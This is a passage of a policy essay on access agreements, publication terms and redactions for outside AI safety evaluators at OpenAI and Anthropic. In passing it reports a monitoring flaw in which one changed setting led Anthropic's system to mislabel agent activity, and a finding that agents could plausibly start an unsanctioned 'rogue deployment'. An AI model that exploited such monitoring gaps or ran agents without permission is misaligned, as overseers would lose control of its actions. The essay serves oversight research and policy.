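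Six weeks is also a short time to learn a company's systems. A fixed period makes planning easier, but it can end just as an evaluator finds something interesting. Transluce expects to follow its pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, though it hasn't settled the details with OpenAI. A simple improvement would be to let an evaluator extend the work by a set amount, such as half the original period, to pursue a serious finding.

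### Staff, resources and requests for more

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. There are precedents for such a veto, though it may look like a threat to independence. Charnock and colleagues point out that countries must approve each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their nuclear facilities, partly to protect industrial secrets. Mobile operators also decide which analysts may log in to their systems.

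A company could use security as an excuse to keep out a persistent critic. A contract can reduce this risk by listing the permitted grounds for refusing access and requiring the company to give the evaluator its reason in writing.

Transluce takes no payment but relies on OpenAI for computing power, devices and a workspace. Such resources are worth spelling out in the agreement, because a company could keep every promise of access and still stall a study by supplying too little computing power to run the experiments. If a company pays an evaluator, the fee should never depend on what the evaluator finds, which Charnock and colleagues treat as a minimum condition.

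Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. This is weaker than the rule Charnock and colleagues favour, under which a developer needs a specific reason to refuse. But Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That gives OpenAI some reason to grant requests, since a list of refusals would look bad.

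If the two sides disagree, Transluce first takes the matter to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also approach the committee directly. This is an advantage over the phone-data projects, where a researcher who lost an argument with an operator usually had nobody to appeal to. But the terms Transluce has published set no deadline for a decision, and a three-week appeal would last half the pilot. For a project this short, a committee member should be able to decide within a few days.

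### Talking to employees

Conversations with staff are among the most contested terms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

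Apollo also can't publish information from these discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Some of these terms have sensible reasons. An employee may be wrong, or may be describing a system the company has since replaced, so checking a statement before publishing it protects readers as well as OpenAI. Slack mixes safety discussions with personal matters and business plans. But the approval rule seems hard to defend. An employee who thinks the company is hiding a problem may be the person an assessor most needs to meet, but is unlikely to want the company to know about the conversation.

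METR's three weeks of testing Anthropic's monitoring earlier in 2026 show how much an assessment can depend on inside knowledge. Charnock and colleagues describe a flaw in which changing a single setting made Anthropic's system mislabel its AI agents' activity, making it much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. An engineer who works on such a system could point an assessor to a weakness in minutes.

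Employees also have to feel safe enough to talk. In October 2026, TechCrunch reported on a dispute over researchers OpenAI had dismissed for allegedly sharing information with METR. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings exposed the risks of self-policing. Companies need to be able to punish people who leak trade secrets, but even if these dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor anything they haven't cleared with a manager.

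Employees may not learn from the access agreement what they can tell assessors, because they don't sign it and may never see it. The company should also send all staff a short notice explaining what they may say, and promise not to punish anyone who follows it. The agreement should preserve whatever legal rights whistleblowers have. For Slack, a reasonable compromise would be to give assessors access only to the channels where safety and monitoring teams discuss their work.

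Phone-data contracts offer little guidance on any of this, because when analysts ask an operator's engineers what a column in a dataset means, the engineers have little reason to lie.

### Conflicts and cooling-off periods

OpenAI's rules for the pilots include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which bar evaluators from certain jobs for a time after they finish. A ban on joining a competitor can protect the company's secrets, and a ban on joining the company itself can reduce the temptation to write a friendly report in the hope of a job offer.

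American law offers a model for the second kind. Certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. A year seems about right for AI too, since training methods change quickly and a longer ban would make it harder to recruit from a small pool of experts. Rotating evaluators between assessments also gives them less time to become loyal to a company, although newcomers then have to learn the systems from the start.

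Rules about jobs don't cover the possibility that the company will buy the assessor. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part in the pilots looks much like contract work, and he cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, but an assessor that might sell itself to the company has a much larger interest in staying on good terms with it than an individual hoping for a salary does. A conflict clause should require both sides to disclose any acquisition or investment talks, including those that begin after the work has started.

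### Less than employee-level access

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but the pilots provide considerably less. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Von Arx asked NPR's readers to imagine being an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

OpenAI gave NPR several reasons: no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, the company expects to deepen these relationships over time, and assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

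The lack of standards is a fair reason to start small, especially with four organisations at once. But it is less convincing as an explanation for the whole gap, because Anthropic had no standards either, and a month earlier it gave METR internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk teams. The pilots are still better than having no outsiders inside the company, and the best test of OpenAI's intentions will be whether the assessments planned for 2027 are broader.

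The phrase "employee-like" caused some of the trouble, because employees have such different access. A new salesperson can use Slack but can't see training records. Charnock and colleagues use a better standard, under which an evaluator gets the same access as company staff who do similar risk assessments, or as its senior alignment researchers. Both sides could check this by comparing the evaluator's permissions with those of a particular team.

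### Seven questions to settle

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, set out seven questions that developers and evaluators should answer before an assessment begins. The last column compares OpenAI's pilots, based on the terms that the assessors and OpenAI have announced.

| Question | Options | Recommendation | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of AI agents; limits on what agents can do; model alignment | All three | Mostly alignment and monitoring |
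| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, on a par with internal risk staff | Parts of each |
| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous | Fixed for Apollo and Transluce |
| When does it happen? | When the company chooses, regularly, after set events, or unannounced | If not continuous, regularly and after set events | Pilots, with some follow-up planned |
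| What terms apply? | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Settle all four in advance | Assessors can request more access during the work |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, a notice, a summary or a detailed report | Detailed reports at least quarterly | Reports, which OpenAI can redact |
| Who hears serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a government | A senior employee, then the board; a government if those fail | For Transluce, executives and a board committee |

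If a company decides when evaluators come, it may invite them when it expects good results. A regular schedule avoids this but gives staff time to prepare. Food and drug inspectors avoid that by arriving unannounced, but this would be awkward at an AI company that has to vet visitors and set up devices for them. If evaluators are always on site, the company has no visit to prepare for. American nuclear regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at each plant for similar reasons.

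Continuous assessment needs far more people than the field has now. METR, for example, couldn't keep six people at each of several companies and do much else. It seems sensible to keep permanent teams at the few companies with the most capable models and visit the others regularly.

Legal protection also needs more attention than it got in phone-data projects. Without it, an evaluator who tries to evade a company's monitoring could look like a hacker. Charnock and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. They also warn that a court could demand an evaluator's records. A US federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. A contract can require the evaluator to tell the company about such a demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep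 sensitive parts confidential.

### Breach and the end of a project

Orange's later challenge contract is a useful starting point for dealing with breaches by researchers, as it provides for emergency court orders and sets a deadline for destroying copies. An embedded evaluator normally has no copy to destroy, so an AI company can act faster by switching off the evaluator's login.

A company could abuse that power by accusing an evaluator of a breach just before an embarrassing report and locking the team out. As a safeguard, the agreement could let the company suspend access immediately for security reasons, but only for a few days unless the board committee agrees to extend the suspension. The evaluator should keep the right to report on the work it has already done.

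The agreement also needs remedies for breaches by the developer. If a developer withholds promised records, the evaluator loses little money, so the threat of damages wouldn't deter the developer much. More useful remedies would be extra time to make up for the delay and a right to say publicly that the developer broke the agreement.

When the project ends, the company should close every login, collect its devices and delete any altered versions of the model. The evaluator's notes are harder to deal with because the company will want them destroyed, but the evaluator needs them to defend its report if someone challenges it. Charnock and colleagues mention placing notes in escrow, where an outside party keeps them under agreed rules. An investigator could then consult them after an incident, and neither side could quietly change them.

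### A checklist of clauses

In the last column, "phone data" means the clause carries over from phone-data projects with little change, "adapted" means it needs substantial revision, and "new" means phone-data projects had little need for it. No standard contract covers both kinds of project, so the labels are a judgement based on comparing them.

| Clause | What it should settle | Origin |
|---|---|---|
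| Purpose | Each question or claim, with the evidence needed to test it | Adapted |
| Permissions | Every type of access by name, including which models and dates | Adapted |
| Location | Work stays on the owner's machines and devices | Phone data |
| Participants | The owner approves individuals, but only on listed grounds and with written reasons | Phone data |
| Personal data | Which records about people researchers may see, who reviews each request, and which official approvals are necessary | Phone data |
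| Other partners | No exclusivity; the owner may reuse the terms with others | Phone data |
| Standing terms | The agreement remains in force between projects | Phone data |
| Triggers | Which events start a new investigation, and how soon the company must report them | New |
| Resources | Who pays for what, how much computing power the evaluator gets, and no fee that depends on findings | Adapted |
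| More access | A deadline for each answer and a reason for each refusal | New |
| Employees | What staff may tell evaluators, how to confirm it, and protection from punishment | New |
| Conflicts | Disclosure of money, relationships, job offers and acquisition talks; a cooling-off period of about a year | New |
| Publication | Who controls the report and what the company may remove | New |
| Appeals | A body outside management that decides within days | New |
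| Legal protection | A safe harbour, steps for court demands, and whistleblowers' rights | New |
| Breach by researchers | Immediate suspension, return or deletion of material, and a quick review of whether the suspension was justified | Adapted |
| Breach by the company | Extra time and the right to disclose the breach | New |
| End of project | Closed logins, returned devices, deleted model versions, and notes in escrow | Adapted |

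## Publishing findings that the company may redact

If a relief agency reports that 412 people moved from the hillside suburb to an inland town, the total is large enough to hide who they were. The operator mainly has to protect its subscribers, so the agency can usually publish its evidence along with its conclusion. Orange required researchers in its Senegal challenge to keep the records confidential forever, but they could map how malaria spreads without publishing anyone's record. Even if Orange had checked every paper before publication, it would have had little reason to remove anything except commercial details such as the exact positions of its antennas.

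The evidence for a finding about an AI company is often the information the company wants to keep secret. If an evaluator concludes that a company is getting better at training models with less computing power, the best evidence would be the company's own measurements of its methods, which are also what a competitor would most like to see. Publishing only an average of those measurements doesn't help, because the company may need to keep the average secret too.

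### Approval, silent exit and veto

Evaluators have often needed a company's permission to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, who had to submit any publication for written approval. Anything an unreleased model wrote was confidential. The terms of the contract were also confidential, so a tester would apparently have needed OpenAI's permission even to explain why a report had not appeared.

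OpenAI reviewed drafts for accuracy as well as confidentiality. Evaluators make mistakes, and a company can help by pointing them out, but it shouldn't also decide whether criticism of it is accurate. OpenAI did approve several reports under these terms, including METR's on GPT-5.

METR negotiated a better arrangement for its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a joint public report that no company had a right to approve. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

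A company could also avoid bad publicity by leaving before it had approved the release of any information, in which case METR would not announce its departure. METR wrote the private reports before asking for that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's findings and then drop out.

METR disclosed how its need for good relationships with the companies affected its work. It contested few redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is normal good practice. Avoiding comparisons is a greater loss to readers, because customers and regulators would want to know which company has the weakest safeguards.

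In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms. The review examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions, and relied only on the company's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it completely. It did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

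Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", so the veto evidently didn't guarantee a favorable review. It was still a bad term, because if Anthropic had used the veto, nobody would have seen the statement disclosing it. When a company can veto reviews, readers see only the ones it allowed and can't tell how many it blocked.

### What Anthropic removed in November

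On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on METR's much deeper access inside the company. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to keep competitors from using confidential details to speed up their own work. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

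The published evidence leaves a lot of room for disagreement. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability, and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

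A reader could therefore accept all the published figures and still doubt that progress had doubled. METR had also seen the redacted evidence, but acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Another team might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

Anthropic's reason seems sound for the estimates of algorithmic progress, which could show competitors which lines of research are worth pursuing, but it is harder to assess for the bottlenecks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that one of METR's central conclusions was that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, but accepts the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all. Governments deciding how quickly to prepare would benefit from that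 analysis more than from almost anything else in the assessment.

A redaction that slows down competitors may make the world safer, but it also helps Anthropic's business, so an outsider can't tell which motive mattered more. It also isn't obvious which conclusion Anthropic would have preferred, because rapid progress worries regulators but may please investors.

The table compares the four arrangements described so far.

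| Arrangement | The company's power | What the evaluator could disclose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, published November 2025 | Approve or refuse any publication | Nothing confidential, including the contract's terms, without permission | OpenAI approved several reports |
| METR's four-company pilot, February–March 2026 | Leave silently; redact information about itself | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant | METR published a joint report without some supporting details |
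| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | The veto and the lack of redactions, once the review appeared | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| METR's assessment at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | That Anthropic had made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

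The terms improved over the year, but the November assessment lost far more evidence to redaction than the October review did, probably because METR had seen much more. A review based on one document contains few secrets that the company hasn't already considered, whereas eleven weeks of interviews and internal data produce many. If so, deeper access will often lead to more redactions, and their number is a poor measure of a company's openness.

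### The publication clauses in OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's agreements with Transluce and Apollo Research no longer let it refuse outright to approve a report. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Under the published terms, Transluce can appeal against redactions in the same way as against refusals of access, but it is unclear whether it could refuse a redaction request. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, according to its announcement of the pilots.

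Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This seems worse than the redactions, because some of the most serious failures may happen before release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but missed deception in an internal model, it could publish only the reassuring result.

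METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of what readers can miss when the data leave out internal models. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. He thinks someone with data on only the public models could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and one on tests, internal use and whether anyone would detect such behaviour. Both will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability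 to assess them.

The rule against removing findings because they are unfavourable is good but hard to enforce. Almost everything an assessor learns inside OpenAI is confidential, so the company could usually cite confidentiality even when its real reason was embarrassment. It would help if the company had to name the specific harm each redaction would prevent, such as showing competitors how it filters training data. An appeals body could then judge whether the harm was real.

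The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings, including those the public can't see. The committee can ask questions about an internal model and press the company to fix it. However, it belongs to the foundation behind OpenAI, and readers won't know what it read or whether it acted. The committee could improve on this with little effort by publishing a short statement saying whether the public report gave a fair picture of the full one.

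### What a reader can conclude

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make the results of outside evaluations useful, now that leading companies have promised access to their operations. The distinction in its title applies to the November assessment. Anthropic gave METR a great deal of access, which put METR in a position to find the answer and is a reason to take its conclusion seriously. But readers would need the evidence to check whether that conclusion is right.

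A heavily redacted report should change a reader's mind somewhat, but less than the same conclusion would with its evidence attached. The reader has to rely on the researchers' judgment, much as a patient does when a doctor won't show them the scan. That judgment deserves more weight if the researchers have a good record and don't profit from the conclusion.

Readers should also be careful about what they infer from redactions. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the part it is allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR's overall estimate of about two is very close to the 1.9 it got from the published index, so the redacted evidence may have made METR more confident without changing its estimate much.

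Silent exit creates a different problem by changing which companies readers hear about. Suppose a pilot includes 100 companies, 20 of which have a serious safety problem. After seeing their private reports, half of those 20 leave, along with 4 of the other 80. Of the 86 that remain, 10 have a serious problem. Readers would think the rate was about 12% instead of 20%, even if every sentence in the public report was true.

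The numbers are invented, but the bias should usually run in this direction, since a company with a bad result has more reason to leave. Alarming findings from such a pilot are therefore more trustworthy than reassuring ones. METR concluded that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly could have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. If a fifth company had quietly withdrawn, the finding that agents plausibly could have started a rogue deployment at the other four would still stand, but agents at the fifth might have been able to make one very hard to shut down.

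All four companies stayed despite the first finding, so the exit clause may have done little damage in this case. Staying was also fairly easy, because companies could have METR anonymise information about them. METR treated the exit clause as a concession to get the pilot started, probably a reasonable one for a first attempt. A repeat could announce the participants at the start and record any withdrawals, with or without reasons. The World Bank team's account of its pandemic work is much more useful because it covers the failed attempts as well as the nine successful ones.

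### How far disclosing the limits helps

Evaluators have mainly responded to these problems by describing the restrictions they worked under. METR's reports open with a statement about redactions, and Transluce will document its conditions using a shared standard. Disclosing the restrictions is much better than not mentioning them, just as marking a hidden count as missing is better than letting readers assume it is zero.

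How well disclosing redactions works depends on how much detail the evaluator gives. In the four-company pilot, METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. It also acknowledged that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and the text did not specifically note these removals. Someone who read only the opening statement could easily have thought that almost nothing was missing.

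The table in the November assessment was a clear improvement because it showed readers which kinds of evidence METR had relied on but couldn't publish. It probably also embarrassed Anthropic a little. Headlines about the assessment featured the redactions almost as prominently as the finding, which may make the company consider each redaction more carefully next time.

But readers can't tell from a list of missing items whether those items would raise or lower the estimate. METR could have helped by giving two estimates, one based only on the published evidence and one based on everything it saw. If they were 1.6 and 2.0, readers would know how much of the conclusion they had to take on trust. The gap would reveal something about the hidden evidence, just as subtracting the published district figures from a province's total reveals the missing district's figure. A company that objected to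 the exact figures might accept a statement that the withheld evidence suggested faster progress.

Some limits are hard to disclose. METR found that it couldn't describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Self-censorship is even harder to describe, since an evaluator who softens a sentence to keep a company friendly may not notice doing it. METR warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, but readers can do little with that warning except allow that mild criticism may be understated.

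METR also disclosed that one member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Disclosure works well here because readers can see both the problem and how METR handled it, which they can't do when a measurement is redacted.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further and argues that evaluators should work like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, reasons that the field doesn't yet know how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify neatly. If evaluators published their evidence, outsiders would still have to trust that they weren't lying, but not that they had made every difficult judgement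 correctly.

In her view, this would also let companies learn from one another, bring in scientists who have less to gain from speed, and make it easier to spot a weak or overly friendly evaluator. Redaction affects the last of these, because if evaluators publish only their verdicts, a company can hire the most lenient one without anyone noticing.

Cotra's first benefit only partly conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting. Anything that other companies can learn from could also speed them up, but publishing a good method for monitoring AI agents mostly makes competitors safer, whereas publishing a good training method mostly makes them faster. Contracts could make evidence about safeguards harder to redact than evidence about capabilities, except for weaknesses that the company hasn't fixed yet. This wouldn't have kept much more of the November assessment public, because its subject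 was the speed of Anthropic's research, but it would help with most studies of deception or monitoring.

Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. In its report on the Hugging Face break-in, METR described its methods in an appendix but left out the prompts and code. She still thinks a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as she could. That is a good standard to aim for, but by METR's own account, the November assessment fell short because readers had to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

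### A second reader, a delay or a regulator

Another option is to let a second outsider read everything and report on whether the public version is fair. METR did this for Anthropic in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). It received an unredacted copy of the company's report, and its review covered the redactions made for the public version.

The best evidence that a second reader can help comes from Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private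 indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

It is hard to see how "roughly two" would have helped a competitor. The public wording was technically defensible but gave readers the wrong impression, and only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed this out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Jurkovic and colleagues had a similar experience with the other part of the risk report, where examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

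A second reader can also catch ordinary mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It considered the report's own evidence inadequate. METR published its original review alongside a second one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers could see what the criticism had changed. Other evaluators should publish both versions too, because otherwise a company can quietly fix its report and make the reviewer seem pedantic.

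The second reader needs to be told explicitly to judge the redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, but that METR had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A reader could easily have assumed that METR had checked this.

The November assessment would have needed a second reader from outside METR. A government institute or a university team with no ties to METR would have been the most useful choice, because the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. One or two people could have reviewed it in a few weeks and published only whether METR's conclusions followed from the full evidence and whether each redaction matched Anthropic's stated reason for it. Anthropic would have had to share its secrets with a few more people, but far fewer than if it had published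 them.

Publishing redacted material after a delay would eventually let everyone check the evidence. Training secrets lose value as other companies discover the same methods, so a justified redaction may be unnecessary a year later. Under the terms in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, information stops being confidential after two years unless it is a trade secret. But the trade-secret exception probably covers most of what an evaluator would want to publish, and two years is a long time in this field. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic's models improved as much in the past year as they would have in two years at the earlier pace.

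A better clause would make each redaction expire, perhaps after 12 months, and require the company to justify any extension. For internal models, the ban could end when the company releases the model or after a fixed period, whichever comes first. But delayed publication does not work for urgent warnings. Evidence that a model is deceiving its developers would, like the first Haiti analyses, come too late if it appeared after the company had built the model's successor.

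Urgent findings therefore need to reach someone who can act on them immediately, even if the public has to wait. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. A subpoena could work once, but it depends on politicians taking an interest at the right moment. Requiring companies to routinely send unredacted reports to a regulator would be more reliable, and companies would have less reason to fear that competitors might see them.

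Regulators have weaknesses too. They need staff who can understand the evidence, and they can leak it. A public that distrusts its government won't be reassured that officials have read the unredacted version. Employees may also speak less openly to evaluators if what they say could reach an enforcement agency. A partial solution is to send the regulator the findings and supporting evidence without the names of the staff who provided it.

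Companies and evaluators can do this without waiting for a law. Their access agreement could name a government testing institute to receive the full report on the day the public version appears, or sooner if the evaluator finds something dangerous.
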